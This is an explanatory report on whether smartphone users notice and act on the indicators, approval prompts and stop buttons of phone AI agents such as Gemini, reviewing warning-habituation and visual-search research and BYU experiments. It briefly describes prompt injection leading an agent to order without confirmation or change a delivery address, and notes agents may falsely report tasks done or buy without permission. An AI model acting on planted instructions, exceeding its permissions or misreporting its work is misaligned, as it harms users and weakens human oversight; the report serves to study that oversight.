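# Do people heed the controls on phone agents? Evidence from warning habituation, consent fatigue and indicator studies

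## What a phone agent's controls ask of the user

A phone agent is AI software that carries out tasks on a smartphone by operating its apps. It reads what an app displays, then taps, scrolls and types, so it can work in apps whose developers never built a connection for it. Its maker can limit which apps it opens and make it refuse certain requests, but its safety also depends partly on the user, who has to notice when it is working, read what it asks and stop it when something goes wrong. Most of the evidence on whether users will do this comes from decades of research by psychologists and computer scientists on how people respond to product labels, browser warnings and permission requests.

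### A grocery order

Google's Gemini assistant on Android is one phone agent already in public use. Google announced the feature, which it calls screen automation, in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), initially for two phone series in the United States and Korea. By November 2026 it had reached India, Japan and the UK, according to *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026), a journalist's hands-on test.

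Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists "Add milk and eggs to my grocery cart" as a sample request. After the user speaks or types the request, a small pop-up asks for permission to work in the grocery app. Singh had to grant this permission separately for each app. Gemini may ask for details or present a plan for the user to confirm. It then opens the grocery app in what Google calls a virtual phone environment, a second screen that runs in the background on the same device, and adds the items to the cart. It keeps working even if the user closes the chat. At the end, Gemini hands the task back, and the user checks the order and pays. Singh's own grocery order went roughly this way, after "a bit of back-and-forth".

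Google's help page warns that Gemini may tap the wrong button, add the wrong quantity, report a task as done when it is not, or buy something without permission. Gemini may also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads, such as an email or the content of an app. This is called prompt injection, and Google gives the examples of an agent that places an order without confirmation or changes the delivery address. Google says that its safeguards do not cover every risk and that the user is responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. It describes monitoring the task as the most important protection.

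That advice is hard to reconcile with the reason for using an agent. Google promised in its launch post that Gemini would work in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone". Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a marketing page, suggests calling a car at the end of a date or a meeting without interrupting the conversation. A person who does that is paying attention to someone else while the agent works. Singh did watch the agent, and compared it to watching an infant's first steps, but he was trying a new feature in order to write about it, and he might watch less closely by his tenth grocery order.

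### Indicator, prompt and stop button

Gemini gives its user three kinds of control, and they make quite different demands.

A passive indicator is a dot, icon, light or banner that shows something is happening without interrupting the user or requiring an answer. One example is the notification chip that stays at the top of the screen when the user leaves the view of Gemini's work. According to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*, the user cannot dismiss it while the task runs. Android already has similar indicators for the camera and microphone. The Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators* describes an icon that appears when an app uses either one and then turns into a dot. Studies of whether people notice such dots are the closest evidence on whether they will notice the chip.

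An indicator requires the user's attention throughout the task rather than at a particular moment. The user has to glance at the top of the screen, know what the chip means, and care enough to tap "View progress" and see what the agent is doing. Google says the chip is meant to make clear that Gemini is running, which doesn't show whether Gemini is making a mistake, such as buying the wrong milk.

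An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one action before it happens. Google says that Gemini "aims to ask" before it takes actions such as sending a message to a driver or changing a delivery address. For passwords, payment details and final transactions, it may pause so that the user can do the step by hand. The permission to use screen automation is less specific. Its settings are "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow", and a user who picks "Always allow" also consents to future tasks they haven't thought of yet.

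A prompt spares the user from watching the agent. The user only has to read a short text and decide whether the action is right when the software shows the prompt. But the software has to detect that the action calls for one. Google says on its marketing page that Gemini never spends money until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm, but its help page lists a purchase without permission among the possible mistakes. It is safer to rely on the help page, because it describes what happens when the safeguard fails.

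A stop control is a button or gesture that halts an agent in the middle of a task. A Gemini user can press "Stop task" in the notification, or "Stop response" and then "Stop task" in the chat. The button is available throughout the task, but the user has to notice a mistake in time without being prompted. Stopping also doesn't undo finished steps, such as a message that has already reached the driver.

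The controls differ in what happens when the user does nothing. If the user ignores an approval prompt, the agent waits and doesn't place the order, which is annoying but safe. The action goes ahead, however, if the user ignores the indicator and doesn't think to press the stop button. Prompts have a different weakness, since a user can approve one without reading it.

### From a mistake to a stopped task

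Suppose Gemini, misled by text planted in an app, begins to change the delivery address and no prompt appears. To prevent this, the owner must be looking at the phone, notice the sign that the agent is active, understand what it is doing, judge that the action is wrong, and press stop before the change goes through.

The chain is adapted from research on warnings. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews the field and describes the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), which Wogalter and others published in 1999. In C-HIP, a source sends a warning through a channel, such as a label or a sound, to a receiver. The receiver has to attend to the warning and understand it. The warning must then fit with the receiver's attitudes and beliefs, or change them, and motivate the receiver enough to act on it.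 A warning can fail at any stage, so a researcher who finds that people disregard one can look for the stage where it failed.

Users must notice a control before they can heed it, and its position matters a good deal. Warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space, according to Wogalter and colleagues, who cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning placed on the file cabinet they were using. A prompt that appears just before a payment meets that standard. The chip doesn't, because it sits above whatever the user is reading, while the risky tap happens in a window the user may never have opened.

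Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted C-HIP to computer security. She separated noticing a message from paying attention long enough to take it in. She also added two causes of failure that seldom arise with product labels: interference, as when an attacker hides or imitates an indicator, and lack of capability, as when a password policy requires people to remember random-looking strings, which many cannot do. Cranor offered the framework as a checklist for designers and cautioned against reading it as a strict sequence, since people skip some steps and repeat others. The five-step chain should not be read as a strict sequence either, because someone may notice the chip, forget it, and look again only when a receipt arrives.

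Her framework also places messages on a scale from active ones, which the user must respond to before going on, to passive ones, such as an icon that changes colour and is easy to miss. An approval prompt is near the active end and Gemini's chip is near the passive end. Asking for approval at every tap would not solve the problem, because Cranor expected frequent interruptions over minor risks to teach people to ignore those messages and similar ones about serious risks.

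The phone chain differs from both models in its fourth step. A warning normally exists because someone has already identified a hazard, and the receiver has to believe it and act. Cranor distinguishes warnings from status indicators, which only report the state of a system and leave the user to interpret it. The chip is a status indicator, so the owner has to detect a problem as well as respond to it, which requires knowing what the agent should be doing. An owner who asked for "ingredients for lasagna" may not be sure whether two jars of sauce is a mistake. The fifth step differs too, because the stages of C-HIP have no deadline, whereas an agent keeps working while its owner decides.

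An approval prompt leaves the user with fewer steps. It appears in front of anyone who is using the phone and holds the action until the user answers, so there is no deadline. The user still has to understand the request and judge whether to approve it, and these are the hardest steps to observe from outside.

### Click-through, adherence and catch rate

Researchers mostly observe which button people press. The click-through rate is the share of warnings shown that users dismiss to proceed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured it for browser warnings by counting how often users saw a warning, continued past it or left. Adherence means doing what a warning advises. For a browser warning, it is only roughly one minus the click-through rate, because a person who closes the page out of impatience counts the same as one whom the warning persuaded.

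Neither figure shows why people chose as they did. Akhawe and Felt point out that someone who clicks through may have ignored the warning, failed to understand it, or reasonably decided it was a false alarm. The ideal click-through rate therefore depends on how often the warnings are right. For malware and phishing warnings, false alarms were so rare that the ideal was close to 0%. The ideal was harder to set for certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a website's identity, because a badly configured server can trigger them as easily as an attack can. Some experts wanted users to turn back every time, so that website owners would have to fix their servers. Others wanted users to recognise false alarms and continue, which would make the ideal click-through rate for false alarms 100%.

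With an agent's approval prompts the difficulty is greater still. The prompt gives no advice, so there is nothing to adhere to, and most requests may well deserve a yes. The useful measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a human reviewer refuses or stops. It leaves harmless requests out of the count, and the approval rate consists largely of them. Write *h* for the share of requests that are harmful, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway. Then

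approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*

In a hypothetical case, one request in a thousand is harmful and the user turns down 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps after a change of mind. The approval rate is 96.9% if the user catches every harmful request and 97.0% if the user catches none, which is too small a difference to tell a careful user from a careless one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's agent for writing software. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are checking the requests, but a separate experiment comes much closer. In each session the researchers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053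 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The researchers knew this request was harmful, so an approval was an error. However, Anthropic published the result in support of its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, and the testers were working in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk.

### Evidence from other interfaces

The question for phones is how often an owner will complete all five steps when an agent is about to do harm, and how much a prompt raises that rate. Most of the available results come from other interfaces, so each must be judged by how closely its setting resembles a phone.

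Browser warnings are interruptive, meaning they block the task until the user responds. In that respect they resemble an approval prompt, but they provide little evidence about how people treat a chip that blocks nothing. They also appear when software detects a possible danger, and they recommend turning back. An agent's prompt may appear before an ordinary change of address and not indicate which answer is safer, so a high rate of adherence to browser warnings could overstate how carefully people will read the prompt on a phone.

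Coding agents are a closer comparison, because their users also approve an AI system's actions one at a time, but the volume is very different. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, while the technology site 9to5Google reported that free accounts were limited to five Gemini screen automation requests a day. Someone who orders groceries through a phone agent once a week may stay alert to the prompts for longer than a programmer who answers them all afternoon. But they also get less practice at recognising a bad prompt, and will often answer while doing something else.

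## Why people stop responding to warnings: the competing explanations

Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let a plainly dangerous command through, possibly for one of several reasons. They may have answered so many prompts that they barely noticed another. They may have glanced at the command expecting it to be harmless, because nearly all the others were. Or they may have decided that reading wasn't worth the time when none of their own code was at risk. The reason matters for fixing the problem, because a new design could restore attention dulled by repetition but would do little for someone who has good grounds not to read.

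Four explanations place the failure at different steps between an agent's mistake and the user stopping the task. Habituation and inattentional blindness mainly affect whether the user notices a control. The low-prevalence effect affects how the user judges what the control shows, and rational neglect affects whether the user thinks looking is worth the effort.

### Habituation

Habituation is a form of learning in which the response to a stimulus weakens after repeated exposure. *Habituation to pain*, a review of pain studies, quotes the standard definition, which excludes weakening caused by sensory or muscle fatigue.

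Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that repeated stimulation sets off two processes in the nervous system, one that weakens the response and one that strengthens it, which they called sensitization. The two develop independently, and their combined effect determines the observed behaviour. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, trace the theory to recordings from the spinal cords of cats. Some neurons responded less with each repetition, while others responded more at first and then less, so a response can grow before it shrinks. According to Prescott (1998), in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks*, a strong enough stimulus can even produce lasting sensitization instead of habituation.

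A loud, alarming warning might therefore hold people's attention for its first few showings, an advantage that a faint one lacks. *Learning in Plants*, which applies the same ideas to the touch-sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists among the usual features of habituation that it happens faster when stimuli are weak or frequent. Gemini's notification chip is a weak stimulus that appears with every task, so if habituation is the explanation, users should soon stop responding to it.

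*Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) lists the features of habituation, as revised at a 2007 meeting of researchers who study it in many species. Four of the features matter most for warnings. The response declines with repetition, usually steeply at first, until it levels off. It recovers, at least partly, when the stimulus stops for a while. A strong new stimulus can bring back the response to the old one. Habituation also generalizes to similar stimuli.

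Recovery may help people who use a phone agent only now and then. But over several rounds of repetition and rest, the response falls faster or further each time, according to the table in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*. Habituation can also generalize, so a person who has dismissed hundreds of app permission requests may respond weakly to the very first agent prompt if it looks like one of them. A designer can try to prevent this with a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown, but the changes have to be large enough for the user to treat it as something new.

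Habituation may also depend on where it happened. Dissegna and colleagues give the example of a person who sleeps soundly beside a ticking clock but lies awake when the same clock is next to the sofa. In one experiment they review, people did a visual task while a distracting object kept appearing over a background image, such as a country landscape. The next day, people who saw the same background still ignored the object, but it distracted those who saw a different one, such as an industrial landscape. Two studies that measured skin conductance found no effect of context, and Dissegna and colleagues call the human evidence scant. If the effect is real, someone who approves grocery prompts without thinking may still pay attention to a similar prompt in a banking app.

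A theory Wagner developed in the 1970s predicts this effect. Closely spaced repetitions produce strong short-term habituation, but widely spaced ones should produce longer-lasting habituation because they give a person more time to link the stimulus with its surroundings. Using an agent only for a weekly grocery order might therefore protect someone less than expected from habituating to its warnings, although applying the theory to errands a week apart is an extrapolation.

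Dissegna and colleagues also describe a newer account by Hall and Rodriguez, in which responses to a stimulus fade because nothing follows it. If they are right, people should keep responding to a warning that is usually followed by real trouble, even if they see it often. Under the other theories, false alarms weaken responses simply by adding to the number of times people see the warning. Brain-imaging and field experiments have tested how quickly responses to security warnings fade, but a falling response alone doesn't show which theory is right.

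### Inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view because attention is on another task. Unlike habituation, it doesn't require repetition, so it can happen the first time something appears. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock coined the term in 1992. In the best-known demonstration, researchers gave people a visual task, had a person in a gorilla costume walk through the scene, and asked afterwards whether they had noticed. Some had not, despite normal eyesight.

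A user who is reading an article while Gemini changes a delivery address is in a similar position. The chip is in plain view, but the user is attending to the article. If the user misses the chip for that reason and not because of habituation, a week without it won't help, and a new colour may not help much. It would be better to interrupt the reading or put the sign where the user is already looking. In studies of camera and microphone indicators, some people miss the indicator on first exposure, which habituation can't explain.

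Repeated use of a phone agent might weaken inattentional blindness while increasing habituation. Viewers in the gorilla experiment did not expect a gorilla, whereas someone who has used Gemini twenty times knows that a chip will appear. Even so, that person may forget to look for it during dinner.

An approval prompt is much harder to miss, but a user can still see the box and the button without noticing the new address between them.

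### The low-prevalence effect

Even people who are looking for a problem tend to miss it more often when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool in displays of overlapping photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

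The volunteers' eyesight had not changed, so the explanation has to lie in how they decided. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying that a target is there. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into a score on the normal curve, they are

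sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

If a person misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the displays without one, sensitivity is 2.95 and the criterion is zero. If the person then becomes more reluctant to report a target but can see as well as before, sensitivity stays the same, but misses can rise to 30% while false alarms fall below 1%.

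This is roughly what happens in the experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion substantially (a standardised effect of 1.80) but did not reliably change sensitivity (0.13). The shift may be overestimated, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The review also lacked usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

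A user would make the equivalent error with an approval prompt if they read the request, felt a slight doubt about the address, and approved it anyway because such requests had always been fine. Teaching them what a suspicious address looks like wouldn't help much, since they can already tell. If they refused at a lower level of doubt, they would block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

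Harmful prompts may be much rarer than the targets in most of these experiments, which typically appeared in 2% to 5% of displays. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined rarer targets using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players adjusted to how often each particular item appeared, which is worrying for agents because harmful actions come in many kinds. A changed delivery address might still be very rare even if harmful requests as a whole were fairly common.

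Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues also found the effect among professionals in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. A short prompt is also easier to inspect than an X-ray of a packed suitcase, so the effect may not be the same size on phones.

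Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people begin to put more things in the rare category. A phone user gets feedback late, such as when the groceries arrive, and may never find out that an agent leaked a private detail. The effect may therefore be weaker on phones than in the laboratory.

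Remedies have a mixed record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked, and these also produced more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues, however, cite other work in which a forced delay helped, so a prompt with a button greyed out for the first few seconds might still be worth testing.

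A simpler idea is to change the question. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments in which about 40 adults each picked out whatever looked most like a target, whether or not one was there. This sharply reduced the low-prevalence effect. An agent could ask the user which detail of an order looks least like what they wanted, though this takes longer to answer than "Approve?"

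### Rational neglect

So far, ignoring a warning has counted as a failure. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that it is often a sensible use of time. Everyone who follows a piece of security advice pays for it in effort, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. He proposes that advice does more good than harm only if

cost < Δ*p* × *H*

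where Δ*p* is the reduction in a person's chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm a victim suffers.

Phishing is Herley's clearest example. He took an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim each year and assumed that each victim spends ten hours recovering, an average of 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long, even if it prevented every attack. Counting money doesn't change the conclusion, because he put annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents for each adult online, and banks usually refunded the victims.

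The same rule gives a break-even point for approval prompts. Let *t* be the seconds it takes to read one, and *p* the share of prompts that guard against real harm (the *h* of the approval-rate formula). Let *d* be the share of harmful requests that a careful reader catches and a reflexive clicker would let through. Reading a prompt then prevents a harm with probability *p* × *d*, and it pays only when

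*H* > *t* / (*p* × *d*)

with *H* measured in seconds of the user's time. Take *t* = 10, *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.5, which are illustrative values rather than measurements from phones. In 2,000 prompts there are on average two harmful requests, and the careful reader catches one of them. Reading all 2,000 takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. Herley values an hour at $14.50, twice the US minimum wage, and at that rate the harm must exceed about $81. The wrong carton of milk doesn't come close, but a week's groceries sent to a stranger might. Someone who answers one prompt a day would wait about five and a half years for each catch.

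The break-even harm is sensitive to all three inputs. If software automatically approved the obviously safe requests, so that one in a hundred of the remaining prompts was harmful, it would fall to 33 minutes. If the prompt took three seconds to read instead of ten, it would fall to an hour and 40 minutes. But the low-prevalence effect raises it, because reading prompts is less useful to people who miss more of the harmful ones. For a reader who catches only 27% of harmful requests, as the game's players did with the rarest items, the harm must exceed 10.3 hours for reading to be worthwhile.

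### Rare disasters and harm to other people

The calculation uses the average harm per user, though the losses people fear are rare and very large. Herley argues that users are right to care about the average, and he thinks that security experts rely too much on the worst case. For an attack that reaches 0.37% of users, the harm to a victim is about 270 times the average harm per user.

He is right that a frightening possibility doesn't by itself justify a daily chore, but the average loss has to include rare disasters. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful requests would cost the user $20 and the other would cost $10,000. The average loss is about $120, which is above the $81 threshold at which reading becomes worthwhile, even though almost every loss the user experiences or hears about is too small to justify it. People who learn from experience alone would probably conclude that they can stop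 reading. Many people also dislike a large loss more than its average cost suggests, which is why they buy insurance. For phone agents, the size of the rare losses is the least certain number in the calculation.

Who bears the loss also matters. Herley notes that US banks guaranteed refunds and that federal rules limited a customer's liability for many unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reported them promptly. Google, by contrast, says that users are responsible for Gemini's mistakes. A refund also cannot undo a sent message. If an agent sends a friend's address to a scammer, the friend suffers most of the harm, so a user who considers only their own losses will read less than they should. This objection does not weaken Herley's phishing example, because his $60 million includes the banks' losses, but it is stronger for agents that can send messages and share other people's information.

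The calculation also treats the rate of attacks as fixed. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. He also notes that phishing sites almost never used certificates, because attackers would rather go without one than risk a warning. If so, the warnings influenced attackers even though they caught nobody. Similarly, attackers might have more reason to plant instructions for phone agents if users approve everything.

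### Telling the explanations apart

Herley's argument shows that ignoring a prompt can be reasonable, but not that people ignore it because doing so is reasonable. Someone may have habituated to a prompt that was never worth reading. The explanations can all be true of the same person, and a successful remedy doesn't always show which one was responsible. For example, a redesigned prompt that is also shorter could work because it looks new or because it takes less time to read.

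The low-prevalence effect and rational neglect are especially hard to separate, because under both, people should respond better when a larger share of warnings are real. One way to separate them is to change the stakes without changing the frequency. A person who weighs effort against reward should look harder for a rare target if the reward is large enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards helped people find rare targets, but frequency had the stronger influence when the rarer targets had the larger rewards. This suggests that people don't simply multiply the odds by the stakes, though a much larger reward might have changed the result.

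In the table, a "redesign" means a change only to a warning's appearance, and "fewer false alarms" means fewer warnings about harmless actions, with the number of real threats unchanged.

| Explanation | On first exposure | After a redesign | After a rest | With fewer false alarms | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Strong response, unless the warning resembles a familiar one | Response recovers if the new look is different enough | Response recovers at least partly | Response fades more slowly, because people see fewer warnings | Show warnings less often and vary their appearance |
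| Inattentional blindness | People may miss it | Little change while attention stays elsewhere | No change | No change | Interrupt the task, or put the sign where the user is looking |
| Low-prevalence effect | Little effect until people learn or expect that harm is rare | No change | Little change | People catch a larger share of the harm | Filter out safe requests; add test cases with feedback |
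| Rational neglect | Depends on what people expect to lose | No change | No change | More people read, once they learn that warnings are usually right | Use short prompts, and only for costly actions |

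## Experiments on repeated warnings: brain scans, eye tracking and three weeks of app installs

Habituation to security warnings is hard to measure. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven earlier studies of it, and in seven of them the researchers only inferred habituation from what people did or said. In Krol and colleagues (2012), for example, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those who ignored it later said they had done so because they saw warnings every day. A habituated person might give that answer, but so might someone who had sensibly decided that warnings weren't worth reading.

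People don't notice themselves habituating, so asking them about it doesn't help much. Vance and colleagues, most of them then at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, measured responses to warnings directly, first with brain scanners and eye trackers and later on students' own phones.

### What a scanner and an eye tracker measure

Parts of the brain respond less to a picture each time it reappears. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression and use it as a sign of habituation. Functional MRI (fMRI) can detect it because brain activity changes the amount of oxygen in nearby blood. The scanner tracks those changes in cubes about 3 millimetres across, so researchers can tell which parts of the brain are responding (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?*).

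Tiredness also weakens the response, so the researchers mix in pictures the person has never seen. If the response to repeated pictures falls further than the response to new ones, tiredness can't fully explain the drop.

An eye tracker records where a person is looking, in this case 1,000 times a second. Eyes move in quick jumps, with brief rests called fixations in between. People make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before, even when they don't consciously recognise it.

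Neither brain scanning nor eye tracking shows whether someone has understood a warning or will obey it. A person who already knows what a warning says may need fewer fixations to take it in, just as a driver needs only a glance at a familiar road sign.

Researchers also disagree about what causes repetition suppression. Some think that nerve cells that have just responded need time to recover. Others think that the brain predicts what it is about to see and responds less when the prediction is right. Recent work suggests that both contribute, according to the appendices to Vance and colleagues' 2018 paper. If prediction is part of the cause, a change that breaks the prediction should restore the response. Polymorphic warnings are based on this idea.

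### The second showing

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centres the second time people saw a warning, and further declines after that, a pattern typical of habituation.

Anderson, Vance and colleagues then looked for changes to a warning's appearance that would slow the decline. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), they developed twelve variations and tested them on 25 people in a brain scanner. Four held attention better than the rest: adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appeared, and making it zoom in. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell less for polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance, than for fixed ones.

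Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) had already tested a simpler version of the idea. When they shuffled the positions of a warning's buttons, people ignored it less often in risky situations. Shuffling may work for a different reason than a red background does, though, because it stops people from clicking where they always click, even if they pay no more attention to the text.

### Five days in a scanner

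These scans each covered a single session, so they couldn't show whether attention comes back overnight. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for five days. In each session, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, and 160 of these were security warnings. Twenty fixed warnings appeared four times each, and 20 polymorphic warnings appeared once in each of the four designs that had worked best. The other 100 images showed ordinary software, including 20 new images a day to check for tiredness. Participants had to rate how severe each image was and did so 99.8% of the time.

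On the first day they made an average of 9.1 fixations per warning. This fell to 8.1 on the second day and 7.35 on the fifth, a decline of 19%, with more than half of the drop coming between the first two days. The time spent looking fell less, from 2.35 seconds to 2.08, which was still more than two-thirds of the three seconds available. However, they had to give a rating, which gave them a reason to keep looking that a phone owner who wants to get back to a video doesn't have.

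Some of the lost attention returned overnight. Within a day, participants made about 0.25 fewer fixations on a warning with each repetition, or about 0.76 fewer after three repeats. By the next day, they had regained an average of 0.37 fixations, roughly half the loss. The scans showed a broadly similar pattern. Activity in the visual areas fell with repetition and partly recovered by the next session, except on the fifth day, when the recovery was no longer statistically significant.

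Attention to polymorphic warnings fell more slowly than attention to fixed ones. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.20 for polymorphic warnings, compared with 0.31 for fixed warnings. Over the week, the decline was about a fifth slower for polymorphic warnings. However, attention to them didn't recover more overnight, although the researchers had predicted it would. They also drew fewer fixations overall than fixed warnings. Some were animated, and people couldn't fixate on them while they moved.

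Fifteen people is a small sample, but a pilot study had suggested that the effect of repetition is so large that as few as four would be enough to detect it. The difference between the two designs is smaller and less certain. The researchers first searched the brain data for regions where the designs differed and then measured the difference in those same regions, which tends to exaggerate it. Participants also saw 160 security warnings in a quarter of an hour, far more than anyone sees outside a laboratory, and they saw them while lying in a scanner rather than doing an everyday task such as ordering groceries.

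### Three weeks of app installs

The second experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* is much closer to a phone agent's approval prompts. Students used their own Android phones, wherever they happened to be, and the experiment measured their behavior.

Each weekday for three weeks, students visited an online app store, chose three of the ten apps on offer, installed them and ranked them. The researchers had built the store but told the students that it belonged to someone else. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling the user's browsing data.

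The students had instructions not to install any app that asked for one of these four, and they had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. They also read that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. At least one of the first three apps a student picked each day made a risky request, and each app after the third had a 50% chance of doing so.

The warning always looked the same for 55 students, apart from the permissions it listed, while its appearance changed each time for the other 47. The researchers designed 16 versions, half of them animated, and introduced a new set of four every four days.

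The 102 students saw 7,248 warnings in all, or 4.74 each per weekday, and 2,695 of the warnings contained a risky request. The students had explicit instructions to refuse apps that made risky requests. At the start, both groups refused 87% of these apps. By the end, the group with polymorphic warnings refused 76% and the group with fixed warnings only 55%.

The gap of 21 percentage points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% interval of very roughly 6 to 36 points when calculated from the reported test statistic. The results also exclude 32 students who took part for too few days, and people who abandon a repetitive task may differ from those who finish it.

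### The decline per warning

Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers, which makes it possible to estimate how much each warning weakened the next response. The model works in log-odds. If *p* is the probability that a student refuses a risky app, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For fixed warnings, the main part of the model is

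log-odds of refusal = 2.082 − 0.027*n*

where *n* is the number of warnings, safe or risky, that the student has already seen. To turn log-odds *L* back into a probability, use

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

At the start *n* is zero, so the log-odds are 2.082 and the probability of refusal is about 89%. The average student saw 71 warnings over the three weeks. After that many, the log-odds are 2.082 − 0.027 × 71 = 0.165, and the probability is about 54%. Each warning reduces the odds of refusal by about 2.7%, a change that is hardly noticeable on any one day.

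For polymorphic warnings, the log-odds fall by only 0.012 per warning. The model's estimated starting point is also slightly higher for that group, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on, and both groups began at 87%. If the model uses the same starting point for both groups, the polymorphic group ends at about 77%.

This calculation leaves out recovery. In the full model, the log-odds of refusing a risky warning were 0.787 higher after a rest of a day or more, which more than doubles the odds. The table shows how much difference recovery would make.

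| Warnings already seen | Fixed | Fixed, after a day's rest | Polymorphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | – | 89% |
| 20 | 82% | 91% | 86% |
| 40 | 73% | 86% | 83% |
| 71 | 54% | 72% | 77% |

The percentages illustrate the model and are not separate measurements. They come close to the observed results partly by luck, because the first column is calculated as if none of the students' answers followed a night's rest, and some did. The recovery term is also uncertain. Its standard error is more than half the estimate, and it is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

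Students also differed a great deal. Repetition, rest and design together explained about 10% of the variation in their answers, and adding individual differences raised that to about 35%. An average of 54% can therefore include some people who still refuse nearly every risky app and others who have largely stopped checking.

Someone who answers one agent prompt a week would take more than 16 months to see 71 of them, with a rest before each one. The middle column may describe that person better than the first, but the longest rest in the experiment was usually a weekend, so the model provides no evidence about gaps of a week or more.

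### Why the refusals fell

The students' behaviour fits habituation, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so after a week a student could reasonably have concluded that the warnings were false alarms.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the group with polymorphic warnings kept refusing more often, even though nothing went wrong for either group. They add that the brain scans had already shown that repetition alone weakens the response.

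The first point is good, because the lack of consequences was common to both groups and can't by itself explain the gap between them. But it doesn't explain why refusals fell in both groups, by 32 points in the fixed group and 11 in the polymorphic group. The 11-point drop could be due to habituation that the new designs failed to prevent, to crying wolf, or to both. The second point is weaker, since a student can look at a warning less closely and still remember to refuse.

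Refusing an app also made more work for the students, because they had to find another one, which might make a risky request too. Over three weeks, some probably decided that the extra tapping wasn't worth it. It's hard to say how much of the decline this rational neglect accounts for. Afterwards, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at an average of 6.03 out of 7, and about the safe ones at 1.97. So they still thought the risky permissions were dangerous, although they may have stopped believing that this particular store would harm them.

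A fourth possibility is habit, a learned sequence of actions that a cue sets off, such as tapping "Accept" whenever a box appears. Habituation, by contrast, weakens attention. Changing the look of the box could disrupt a habit as well as revive attention, so the comparison between the two groups can't separate the two effects. A polymorphic prompt would help in either case, but if habit is the main problem, moving the buttons might help just as much as redesigning the rest of the box.

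The analysis also covers only the risky warnings, so it doesn't show how often students turned down safe apps. Without that rate, we can't tell whether students became worse at spotting risky requests (lower sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or more willing to accept everything (a shifted criterion).

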